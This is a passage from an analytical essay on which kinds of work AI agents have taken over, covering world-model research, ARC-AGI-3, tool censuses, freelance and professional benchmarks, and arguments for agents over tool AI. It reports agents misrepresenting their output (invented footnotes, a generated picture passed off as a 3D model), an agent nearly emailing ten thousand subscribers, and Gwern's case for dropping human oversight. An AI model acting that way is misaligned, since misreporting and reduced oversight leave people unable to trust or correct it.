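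The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, the goals might be that at most three of the next ten reminder emails lead to an order, or that at least four do. A competent agent pursues the more likely one, and its first action can reveal which it has chosen. Repeating this with other thresholds shows where its choice changes, and so roughly how often emails lead to orders. The agent's behaviour contains this information, so the agent doesn't need a table of probabilities.

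Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, and that nobody could recover even a partial one from its choices. This fits the rule-bound refund, which software can issue without predicting anything.

They tested their method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard of competence. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

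#### How far this applies to a product launch

A real market violates most of the assumptions. Probabilities change when a rival launches its own box, and a bankrupt company can't return to where it started. The company also sees only a small part of what its customers and competitors do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result holds for agents that see only part of their environment, which would remove that last objection, but markets that keep changing remain a problem.

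Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't imply that the agent plans with its model. The agent also doesn't need to know about rare events, because the relative error can be very large when $p$ is small. For example, an agent could sell lunch boxes successfully for years and be badly wrong about the chance of a safety recall.

Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. When nobody can learn that model in advance, the agent has to learn it on the job, and the environment limits how fast it learns. If a company sells forty boxes a week, an agent can learn from only forty sales a week, however fast it runs.

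The theorem rules out AI becoming good at executing long and varied plans before it learns to predict their effects. It doesn't imply that world models come first, since the same training can produce both abilities at once. It also doesn't establish when AI will be able to write down a model that people can use.

### Good predictions and bad maps

A system that predicts well may still have a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each network learned to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far, without seeing a map. Almost all predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys.

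A network that predicts legal turns has not necessarily learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, without using any information about the board. They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a network treats the same onward routes as legal after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The shortest-route network scored only 0.10 out of 1.

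It also performed badly when forced to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal ones at random, the share of journeys it completed with only legal turns fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. A network trained on random wandering was much more robust, but its share fell to 51 per cent when they replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

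Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the wandering network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets like flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. Language models had a similar problem with logic puzzles about seating. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on the stricter test.

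Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the wandering network's internal activity and came to a different conclusion about its map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity almost perfectly. They also activated the network's representation of one intersection and gave it a move. For 77 per cent of the streets, the other representation that grew most was that of the intersection where the move really led. When they changed the taxi's encoded position, the network's next move usually changed to match, which suggests that it uses this map.

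They attribute the failures to the network losing track of which intersection the taxi is at. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. When the taxi is on a long journey and still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The network then proposes a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the problem.

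Beckmann and colleagues studied the wandering network in most detail, and it was also the most robust, so their explanation may not cover why the shortest-route network collapsed after a few detours. The two groups also define a good model differently. Vafa and colleagues judge the network by the routes it accepts, while Beckmann and colleagues judge it by what it represents internally. Behaviour is what matters to a company that wants to know whether an agent's launch plan will still work if a shipment is late, but a developer trying to fix the agent needs to know whether its map is wrong or it has lost its place on the map.

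None of this conflicts with the theorem, which applies to agents that do well on every goal up to a certain length. The taxi networks did well on ordinary journeys and badly on unusual ones, so they didn't meet that standard.

Beckmann and colleagues also provide rare direct evidence about the order of learning. In the training run they followed, the network learned which turns were legal and which direction led to the destination before it learned to locate itself precisely. When they removed the part that tracks the destination's direction, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places. Modelling and acting therefore had partly separate mechanisms, but the network learned to act on its model before the model was complete.

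### ARC-AGI-3

Each environment in the *ARC-AGI-3* test is a game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, work out how to win and then do it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed on first sight.

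The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent on a level, and the test stops an AI that takes five times as many. Later levels count for more, so completing only the first level of a five-level game as efficiently as a person would earn 6.7 per cent. The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent overall, so it completed very little.

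In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same kind of conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In this standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a second set-up, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. It scored 96.7 per cent there even with its reasoning setting at "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Much of the remaining difficulty in the standard set-up must therefore have come from what the model lost between turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

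TNW also warns against a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement over Sol.

With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Once a leading model works out the rules, it usually acts about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in the games it could solve. At least in these games, understanding the world seems to have been harder for AI than executing a plan.

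ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path. It added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. These are written world models in the sense used above, and Astra built them while playing.

#### What the score leaves open

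Unlike a product launch, the games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite way to win, and nothing changes while the model thinks. ARC Prize says the test doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The test also gives one score for all four components, so the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent doesn't show how much each improved.

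Some of the rise could come from practice on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this happened with earlier versions of the test. Gemini 3 used the test's colour numbering in its reasoning without having been given it. For the new version, the designers made the private games different from the public ones, which makes practice less useful but can't rule out its influence.

Astra's best run was also expensive, at $18,817 for what the paper lists as 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

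Agents can fail at ordinary office work for reasons that the games don't test. In Epoch AI's trial, the researcher asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, part of a publishing job that takes him about two hours. Claude, running in a browser, struggled to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied it but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The researcher also cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. The trial predates Astra, which OpenAI calls the world's best computer use model, by seven months, so these failures may no longer be typical. But they show why a high score on unfamiliar games can't replace a test of routine work.

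### Evidence from 177,000 tools

If AI automates the three kinds of work in sequence, the tools that agents use might reflect that order. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public MCP tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI model sorted them into tools for perception, reasoning and action, and human experts agreed with its choice 81 per cent of the time.

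| Class | Examples | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching the web, reading a database | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Breaking down a task, calculating | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Editing files, controlling a browser, making payments | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers have made more tools for reading than for acting, but users now download action tools far more often. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. At first sight, agents seem to read first and act later.

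The classes don't match the three kinds of work very well, though. An agent that uses a browser to collect prices is gathering data, but Stein counts tools for controlling a browser as action. Running code also counts as action, even if the code forecasts sales. Reasoning tools are rare at least partly because a language model can reason without calling a tool. So the 3.3 per cent doesn't measure how often agents build world models, and some of the growth in action tools may come from data gathering.

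Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool packages. Installing a package counts as one use of every tool in it, even if the agent never calls most of them. The figures also leave out tools that run on a provider's servers or inside a company, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Because the period began with the release of MCP, the early figures may reflect which tools were quickest to publish more than what agents could do.

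The subject of the work makes a much clearer difference. Packages for software and other IT work account for 90 per cent of downloads, while those for business management, finance and customer service, which would cover most of the work in a product launch, account for 5 per cent. Stein's sample leans towards developers, but IT still made up about 80 per cent of use on another platform, whose figures also include remotely hosted tools.

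### Stages or parts of one ability

The three tasks can be done separately. The lunch box company can buy a list of competitors from one supplier, commission a forecast from another and run the launch itself. AI can therefore automate one task without the others, and a person can connect them.

Gathering data, building world models and executing plans overlap too much as abilities to form a sequence. Web research is itself an agentic task, and it also requires the agent to predict where the information is likely to be. Executing a plan produces new data, such as the first week of sales, which is the best evidence the company will have about its price. Astra's programs for the maze game came from the same process of acting to learn the rules and using them to choose the next action.

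One objection is that parts of an ability can improve at different times. The ARC-AGI-3 designers found evidence of this in early 2026. In one variant of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with software that included a strategy built in by researchers. It could evidently carry out the moves once people had supplied some of the understanding. In another game, it scored 0.0 per cent with or without that software. In the first game, at least, execution was ahead of modelling, the opposite of the order the three-part claim suggests.

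The claim that these kinds of work are automated before others is true only of some tasks of each kind. Collecting prices from websites is easy to automate, unlike watching children open lids. AI can build a model of a game with fixed rules, but a forecast for a new product is much harder to get right, partly because the company can't check it until after the launch. Publishing a product page happens in software and is easy to undo, whereas ordering 10,000 boxes from a factory is expensive and irreversible. A company automating its launch one task at a time would probably start with some tasks from each of the three stages and leave others from each to its staff.

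## Which tasks AI agents have taken over so far

Nobody keeps a register of the tasks AI agents have taken over, so the best available evidence is indirect. It comes from the tools developers publish, how people use AI, agents' scores on paid or professional work, and the output of firms that use agents. None of these is enough alone, because a published tool may have no users, and people who give work to an agent may still redo it.

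### Tools that developers have published

In May 2026 Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 public MCP servers. For each tool, it found the closest task in O*NET and asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task from end to end. Only 2.6 per cent did, or about 18,000 tools.

That small share depends on how finely developers divide their work. Cohere sorted the other tools that describe some kind of work into 1,136 groups, and 693 cover parts of tasks that O*NET records whole. For example, O*NET lists "Maintain configuration control" as one task, and developers have published dozens of tools that each do part of it. Another 411 groups span several recorded tasks, such as collecting, organising and analysing meeting transcripts. An agent can combine tools, so AI may be able to do a task that no single tool covers.

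Counting tasks is more informative than counting tools. The tools that passed the test cover 1,380 O*NET tasks, about 15 per cent of those that software could perform. The tools are spread very unevenly. Graphic designers have tools for 11 of their 15 software-based tasks, and one of those tasks, generating new images, has more than a thousand tools. Of 923 US occupations, 419 have no tools.

#### Routine and specialised parts of a job

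Cohere also ranked the tasks within each of 178 occupations from most routine to most specialised. On average, the tasks that tools covered fell almost exactly in the middle. They were closer to the specialised end in computing and healthcare, and at the routine end in legal, production and sales occupations.

This matters because two jobs can lose the same share of their tasks and end up very differently. When offices computerised, accounting clerks and inventory clerks had nearly equal shares of their work exposed. Wages then rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Cohere measures the difference by how much the average expertise of a job's tasks would change if AI took over the ones that have tools:

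$$\Delta E = \bar{e}_{\text{remaining}} - \bar{e}_{\text{all}}$$

Suppose a job has four tasks that require expertise levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. Automating the most routine task raises the average to 6 and makes the job harder to enter, while automating the most specialised one lowers the average to 4, so more people can do the remaining work.

Cohere concludes that specialised work is hard to automate when it is physical or interpersonal, and easier when people already do it in software. Another explanation is that developers build tools for work they know. Cohere accepts that this explains part of the pattern, but cites healthcare as evidence that it doesn't explain all of it. That evidence is thin, since the healthcare result covers only five occupations. The clearest individual cases are clinical data managers and biostatisticians, whose work is fairly similar to a programmer's.

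#### What the census leaves out

Cohere thinks the tools that companies build for themselves, which the census misses, probably do more of the back-office work that O*NET describes. The true share could be higher or lower than 2.6 per cent, though Cohere treats that figure as a minimum because it thinks its count can miss tools but can't include too many. The language model classified tools by their names and descriptions, and a description can overstate what a tool does. Counting unpublished tools would also add to the total, but it could only reduce the number of occupations without any tools.

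Instructions for agents seem to have spread more widely than tools. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) studied "agent skills", written specifications of tasks for an agent to carry out, shared on the programming site GitHub. It compared them with 17,951 O*NET tasks and found that they covered nearly the full range of occupations. Most contributors were technically sophisticated early adopters, so this doesn't mean that agents are at work in all those occupations. Writing instructions is also easier than building a tool, and nobody has to show that an agent can follow them. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that agents can't be used in the 419 occupations.

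### How people use AI at work

Usage data are closer to what happens in practice. The Anthropic Economic Index matches millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. It also classifies each conversation by whether the AI automates the task or augments the person doing it, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economics paper that uses the index. The observed exposure scores mentioned earlier, in which programmers and customer service representatives rank highest, also draw on Anthropic's data.

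But people may keep working on a task after the conversation ends. If a lawyer asks for a contract summary and gets one, the exchange looks like delegation, even if she then reads the whole contract herself. The data therefore show which tasks people bring to AI much better than they show which ones they have stopped doing.

Classifying tasks one at a time also hides how they fit together. The economics paper proposes that AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain, which then becomes a single larger task. This could save money by reducing the number of checks. Suppose an agent gets each of three steps right 95 per cent of the time, each check costs $10, and a person charges $100 to redo all three steps or a third of that to redo one. Checking every step costs $30, plus an average of about $5 for repairs, for a total of about $35. Checking only the final result costs $10. All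 three steps are right 86 per cent of the time, so repairs add an average of about $14, for a total of about $24.

If only a person can do the middle step of a sequence, AI can't run the whole sequence and most of the saving disappears. The steps before and after a task can therefore affect when it is automated as much as its own difficulty does. AI may take over a step it does only fairly well because it already does the steps on either side, while an easy step between two meetings stays with a person. O*NET doesn't show this effect because it lists an occupation's tasks without their order.

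OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that workers also give AI tasks from outside their usual occupation, and that some of these become a regular part of their work. If a marketing manager has AI write a small program every week, usage data will show more programming by AI, though no programmer has lost work. OpenAI suggests that jobs could broaden in this way while their titles stay the same.

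Data on freelancers is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. People who work with AI may be taking on bigger jobs, or clients may be paying freelancers to build AI systems, which tends to be a big job anyway. OpenAI sells the technology, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

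### Tests on paid and professional work

Unlike usage data, tests can show whether an agent finishes a job without help. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most realistic of these tests, which uses projects that freelancers had already completed in fields including architecture, video, audio, graphic design, data analysis and web applications.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The test leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to the client,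 and work whose results take a long time to judge.

At launch in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) put the best score in June 2026 at 4.17 per cent, and quoted a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index and didn't expect a rapid jump. By July, Anthropic's Fable 5 held the record at 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is about 38 projects, up from 6 at launch. With so few projects, the new score has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points in either direction, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance.

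Some of the increase came from a better set-up, though. Agents at launch could spend $30 on each project. Newer agents could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent also criticised their work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models.

The budget also affects whether delegation is worthwhile. By the earlier formula, a $150 run on a $200 project is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time, even if checking is free and perfect. At the mean project price of $632.60, the threshold is about 24 per cent. Many runs will have cost less than the $150 limit, which would lower these thresholds. But an agent that succeeds on 15.8 per cent of projects can't take over this kind of work in general. It could be worth using on the types of project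 it does well, if the client knows in advance which those are.

#### Which freelance projects agents complete

Early on, AI agents succeeded mostly at audio work, such as separating vocals, and at image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The most common reason for failure was poor quality, at 46 per cent of failed projects, followed by incomplete work at 36 per cent. These figures describe the agents tested at launch, and newer ones may fail for different reasons.

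Models did about as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, or slightly better, and Mertens and colleagues found much the same for written work. The Center for AI Safety gives music transcription as an example of work that a professional does quickly and AI still can't do, while current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are therefore a poor guide to the order of automation across freelance work as a whole.

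Checking this work is hard to automate too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. After the researchers tuned it to match human ratings of older models, it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and didn't show the crude 3D model the agent had built. A judge has to open the 3D model and look at it to notice this, which agents aren't yet good at.

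#### Why two tests of the same model disagree

AI does much better on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which is which (*ShellBench*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals by February 2026. The same model completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects.

The difference must therefore come from the tests. Freelance projects often require 3D models, video or several files that have to match. GDPval's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Epoch AI researchers Brand and Burnham reviewed both tests and *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. They expect progress on all three to track how useful AI is, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained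 for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole profession.

Human experts judge the work in GDPval and the freelance test. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) was designed for a program to score. The University of California, Berkeley, led the effort, and more than 250 industry experts submitted real projects that had taken them days or weeks, along with the files, the software and a reference answer. An agent might have to extract financial data from a company's annual report or lay out a circuit board. The researchers accepted a task only if a program or an unambiguous set of criteria could judge the result. They rejected "Design an RPG game with monsters" for this reason, but reproducing an existing game was acceptable.

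The best agent in June 2026, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0 per cent of the public tasks. In the hardest group of 38 tasks, no agent completed more than one. The claim in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* comes from the 24.0 per cent result and is now out of date.

Three models took both this exam and the freelance test, using Codex for OpenAI's model and Claude Code for Anthropic's.

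| Model | Freelance projects completed | Exam tasks completed, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 22.0% |

All three models did better on the exam, where a program can check the result. This fits verifier's law but is only weak support for it, because the two tests also cover different kinds of work. GPT-5.5 came last on the freelance projects and first on the exam, so which model is best at real work depends on the task.

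Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists newer results from late 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9 per cent, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4 per cent. The new version has 122 public tasks, while the June set had 152, so the rise from 24.0 per cent may partly reflect the change in tasks. But there has also been real progress, as GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3 per cent of the new version and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 per cent, both using Codex.

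#### Where the exam's agents fail

Scores on the June exam, with partial credit, varied widely by field. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, at roughly 55 to 85 per cent. Business and legal tasks followed at 50 to 55 per cent, and education came last at less than 25 per cent. Sun and colleagues suggest that training has included far more practice with tools in fields close to programming.

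They also examined why Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed. About three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and the researchers concluded that the agent lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out steps. For instance, a third of the public tasks call mainly for graphical software, but agents often wrote a quick script instead of using the program an expert would. Understanding the situation was also harder than acting on it in *ARC-AGI-3*.

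#### Why scores can't rank occupations

Agents' scores on tests of different occupations don't show which occupations AI has automated most. On Snorkel AI's page, the best agent completes 46.0 per cent of tasks on the legal test and 30.5 per cent on the insurance underwriting test. The best score on SWE-bench CLI, a test of changes to open-source software, is 16.6 per cent. This lower score doesn't mean that AI has automated less programming than law. Test designers try to find tasks that current models fail, so programming tests get harder as agents improve at programming.

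The choice of tests may also affect which tasks AI automates first. Sun and colleagues argue that progress in a field speeds up once researchers have a widely used test with checkable answers, as happened in computer vision with ImageNet. They divided computer-based work into 55 fields and found that 16 major earlier tests did not cover 13 of the fields at all. If their argument is right, AI will improve more slowly in those 13 fields, partly because few developers are trying to raise a score there. This is hard to verify, because researchers also tend to build tests for fields where they expect progress.

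### Programming inside firms

Firms have reported more about what agents do in programming than in any other occupation. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of merged code, but this doesn't measure how much of a programmer's work Claude does.

AI appears to have increased the output of finished software much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

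These figures are compatible if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes a share $s$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part $k$ times faster while the rest stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

An increase of 180 per cent means $k$ is 2.8. For output to rise by 30 per cent, $s$ must be about 36 per cent. With that share, even instant coding would raise output by only about 56 per cent. The calculation is rough, since 180 per cent is the top of a range and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. Some of the extra code may also have little value, which could be why downloads rose less.

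Agents can take over much of the coding, which leaves deciding, reviewing and releasing as the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects this to happen in other jobs too. For example, its staff prepare for podcasts by writing questions. If AI came to write better questions, the hard part would become understanding them and asking good follow-ups during the recording.

Epoch AI also gives a commercial reason for programming to come early. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software engineering and $25 billion for writing. For a developer choosing what to train an agent to do, software work is therefore worth about nine times as much as writing, and its results are easier to check.

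### The order so far

Programming comes first in almost all of this evidence. It dominates the published tools and, in Stein's data, accounts for most downloads. Programmers have the highest observed exposure, and firms report that agents write much of their code. These four kinds of evidence aren't fully independent, because programmers build many of the tools and are the most likely to try them. But Demirer and colleagues studied software output itself, and their results suggest that agents have taken over part of the programmer's job, though far from all of it.

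Finding information, analysing data, writing reports and producing images or audio seem to come next. Agents completed some freelance projects of these kinds early on, and graphic designers have tools for most of their software-based tasks. Agents can produce a finished logo more easily than a building plan with exact dimensions, so different design tasks fall at different points in the order.

It is harder to tell which tasks agents have taken over in finance, law and insurance. Agents complete a quarter to nearly a half of the tasks on Snorkel AI's main tests in these fields, but only 15.8 per cent on another test, which asks for financial models in spreadsheets. In law, published tools handle only routine, peripheral tasks. Agents may be able to do more legal work than these tools offer, or law firms may keep their own tools private. Lawyers may also still have to check everything, in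 which case a 46 per cent success rate saves them little work.

The sources differ most on customer service. It ranks second to programming in Anthropic's usage data but makes up a very small share of tool downloads. Companies that automate customer service need access to their own orders and customer records, so they have good reason to build private tools that never appear in a public directory. The usage data therefore seem more reliable here, though they don't show how many refunds a person still approves.

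Professional 3D design and video come later. Agents attempt such projects, and their work is visibly improving, but a client would still reject most of it. Physical and interpersonal work seems to come last, based on the shortage of tools and the findings in earlier sections about robots, data and the consequences of mistakes. The tests provide almost no evidence for this because their designers left such work out.

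AI started doing agentic tasks before it could do everything simpler. Fixing bugs was among the first kinds of work that agents did at scale. AI still can't transcribe music to a professional standard, though this takes no more agency than translating a document.

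## Whether agents are worth more than tools

By late 2026, agents wrote much of the code at some companies but had taken over little of most other work. How hard developers try to change that depends largely on how much more customers will pay for AI that does a job than for AI that helps with it. Researchers often call a system "tool AI" if it supplies information or output and leaves the decisions and actions to a person. A navigation app is a tool because it suggests a route but a person still has to drive, whereas a driverless taxi is an agent because it does the driving itself.

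An agent can be worth more than a tool because it can serve people who couldn't do the task with the tool, and its seller can charge for the labour as well. A car navigation app is useful only to someone who can drive and has a car, while a taxi company can also sell to people who don't, and can charge for the whole journey, including the driver's labour. Similarly, in office work, buyers would compare the price of a system that drafts replies to complaints with that of other software, but they would compare the price of one that resolves complaints with the wages of the people who do it now.

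Some of the fiercest critics of agentic AI accept this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories are making AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It is harder to determine how large the advantage is, and for which kinds of work.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

The independent researcher Gwern makes the best-known economic case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. It implies that if a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If the person overseeing a program causes half of the delay in its decisions, speeding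 up the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

Human supervision also adds cost and limits volume. Suppose a task takes 30 actions, and someone who earns $60 an hour spends a minute approving each one. Supervision costs $30 per task, and one person can supervise 16 tasks in an eight-hour day. If the person spends five minutes checking only the finished result, the cost falls to $5 and the number of tasks rises to 96. Better models do not improve either figure when a person spends a minute approving every action. As models become cheaper and faster, the person accounts for a growing share of both the cost and the delay. This is why Gwern expects companies to replace people even with AI that is worse in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

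Eventually, keeping a person involved may make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern adds that human error causes most airline accidents, so pilots may not make flying safer overall. This evidence is weaker because accident figures leave out the accidents that pilots prevent.

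Chess and trading are unusually favourable cases for agents. Both have clear rules and quick results, and most businesses don't compete in microseconds. Trading firms also restrict which actions their programs can take, so a program can act without a person making each decision and still be limited in what it does. Speed also makes faults harder to stop in time. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, where people struggled to understand a fault and intervene before the losses mounted.

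Gwern concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want", and that buyers will prefer them unless they are considerably worse than tools. Regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but he thinks the pressure will always be there. (He also argues that AI learns better when it can act, a claim that doesn't depend on what customers want.)

The condition about being considerably worse matters a great deal, because a good tool can be worth more than a mediocre agent for work like the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In July 2026 the best agent completed fewer than one in six of them. A client who used it for all of them would still need a person to find the failures and redo most of the work. As in the earlier example of delegation, any failures the person missed could cost more than the agent saved.

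### The argument from usefulness

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without relying on speed. He thinks agentic planning is a powerful and general way to bring about a particular outcome, especially in complex, unfamiliar situations that allow little trial and error. Tasks of this kind include creating and selling a profitable product, running a scientific experiment or a military campaign, and many of the smaller tasks these involve, such as gathering information and allocating resources. Strategic awareness helps with the same tasks, because a system that has to deal with people needs to understand its situation and its options.

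Even a system that only makes forecasts, and never acts on the outside world, may do better if it plans which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow. Some of the demand for better advice could therefore become demand for systems that plan, even if every customer wants to make the final decision.

Carlsmith also counts incentives to build agents that don't depend on anyone wanting agency itself. If people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though their customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, a company that pays for a successful product launch may not care whether an agent runs it, but if an agent is the cheapest way to get that result, the developer has a reason to build one. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, though, and he would be substantially reassured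 if agents turned out to have no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

#### Five reasons to expect other systems

Against his own argument, Carlsmith gives five reasons why an automated economy might rely mainly on systems that don't plan or don't have strategic awareness. The most basic is that many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need either property. This is still true, and it limits how much of the market agents could take, but it does little to reduce demand for agents in tasks that require planning, such as fixing bugs.

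Specialisation could further reduce the need for planning. Like a factory worker, an AI system with one narrow job may not need to understand the whole business. However, Stein found that general-purpose tools have accounted for much of the growth in downloads of action tools so far. Specialised systems can also combine to form an agent. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into smaller tasks. The combination pursues higher earnings, although none of its parts does. People could do some of the steps, including oversight, until they slowed down the rest, as Gwern argues they would.

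Carlsmith's third reason was that few AI systems in 2021 planned with any awareness of the wider world. He accepted that this was partly because nobody yet knew how to build systems that did, but thought it might also be a clue to what would matter economically. This reason has held up least well. Developers began to sell agents once language models could follow a chain of steps fairly reliably, which suggests that the main constraint had been the models' limited ability.

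The risks of agents might also steer companies towards other systems. Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong refunds, already give companies a reason to hold back from using agents. Carlsmith worries most about AI systems that seek power over people, but much of that harm would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. He also notes that some companies will be less cautious than others.

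Finally, planning and strategic awareness might come with properties that would make an AI system's welfare matter morally, which would be a reason not to build it for routine work. Carlsmith admits that companies could widely ignore such concerns. A firm comparing two accounting systems seems unlikely to give them much weight.

He is also wary of his main argument. Claims that AI will need whatever ability people use for a task have a poor record, he says, so AI may turn out to do far more without planning than the usefulness argument suggests. The argument is therefore a reason to expect strong demand for agents, but a poor basis for estimating how strong that demand will be.

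### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Few people have tried to measure the economic advantage of agents. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* addresses this question directly, but its answer, last changed in July 2024, is one sentence without a number. The most detailed attempt, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) from the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045.

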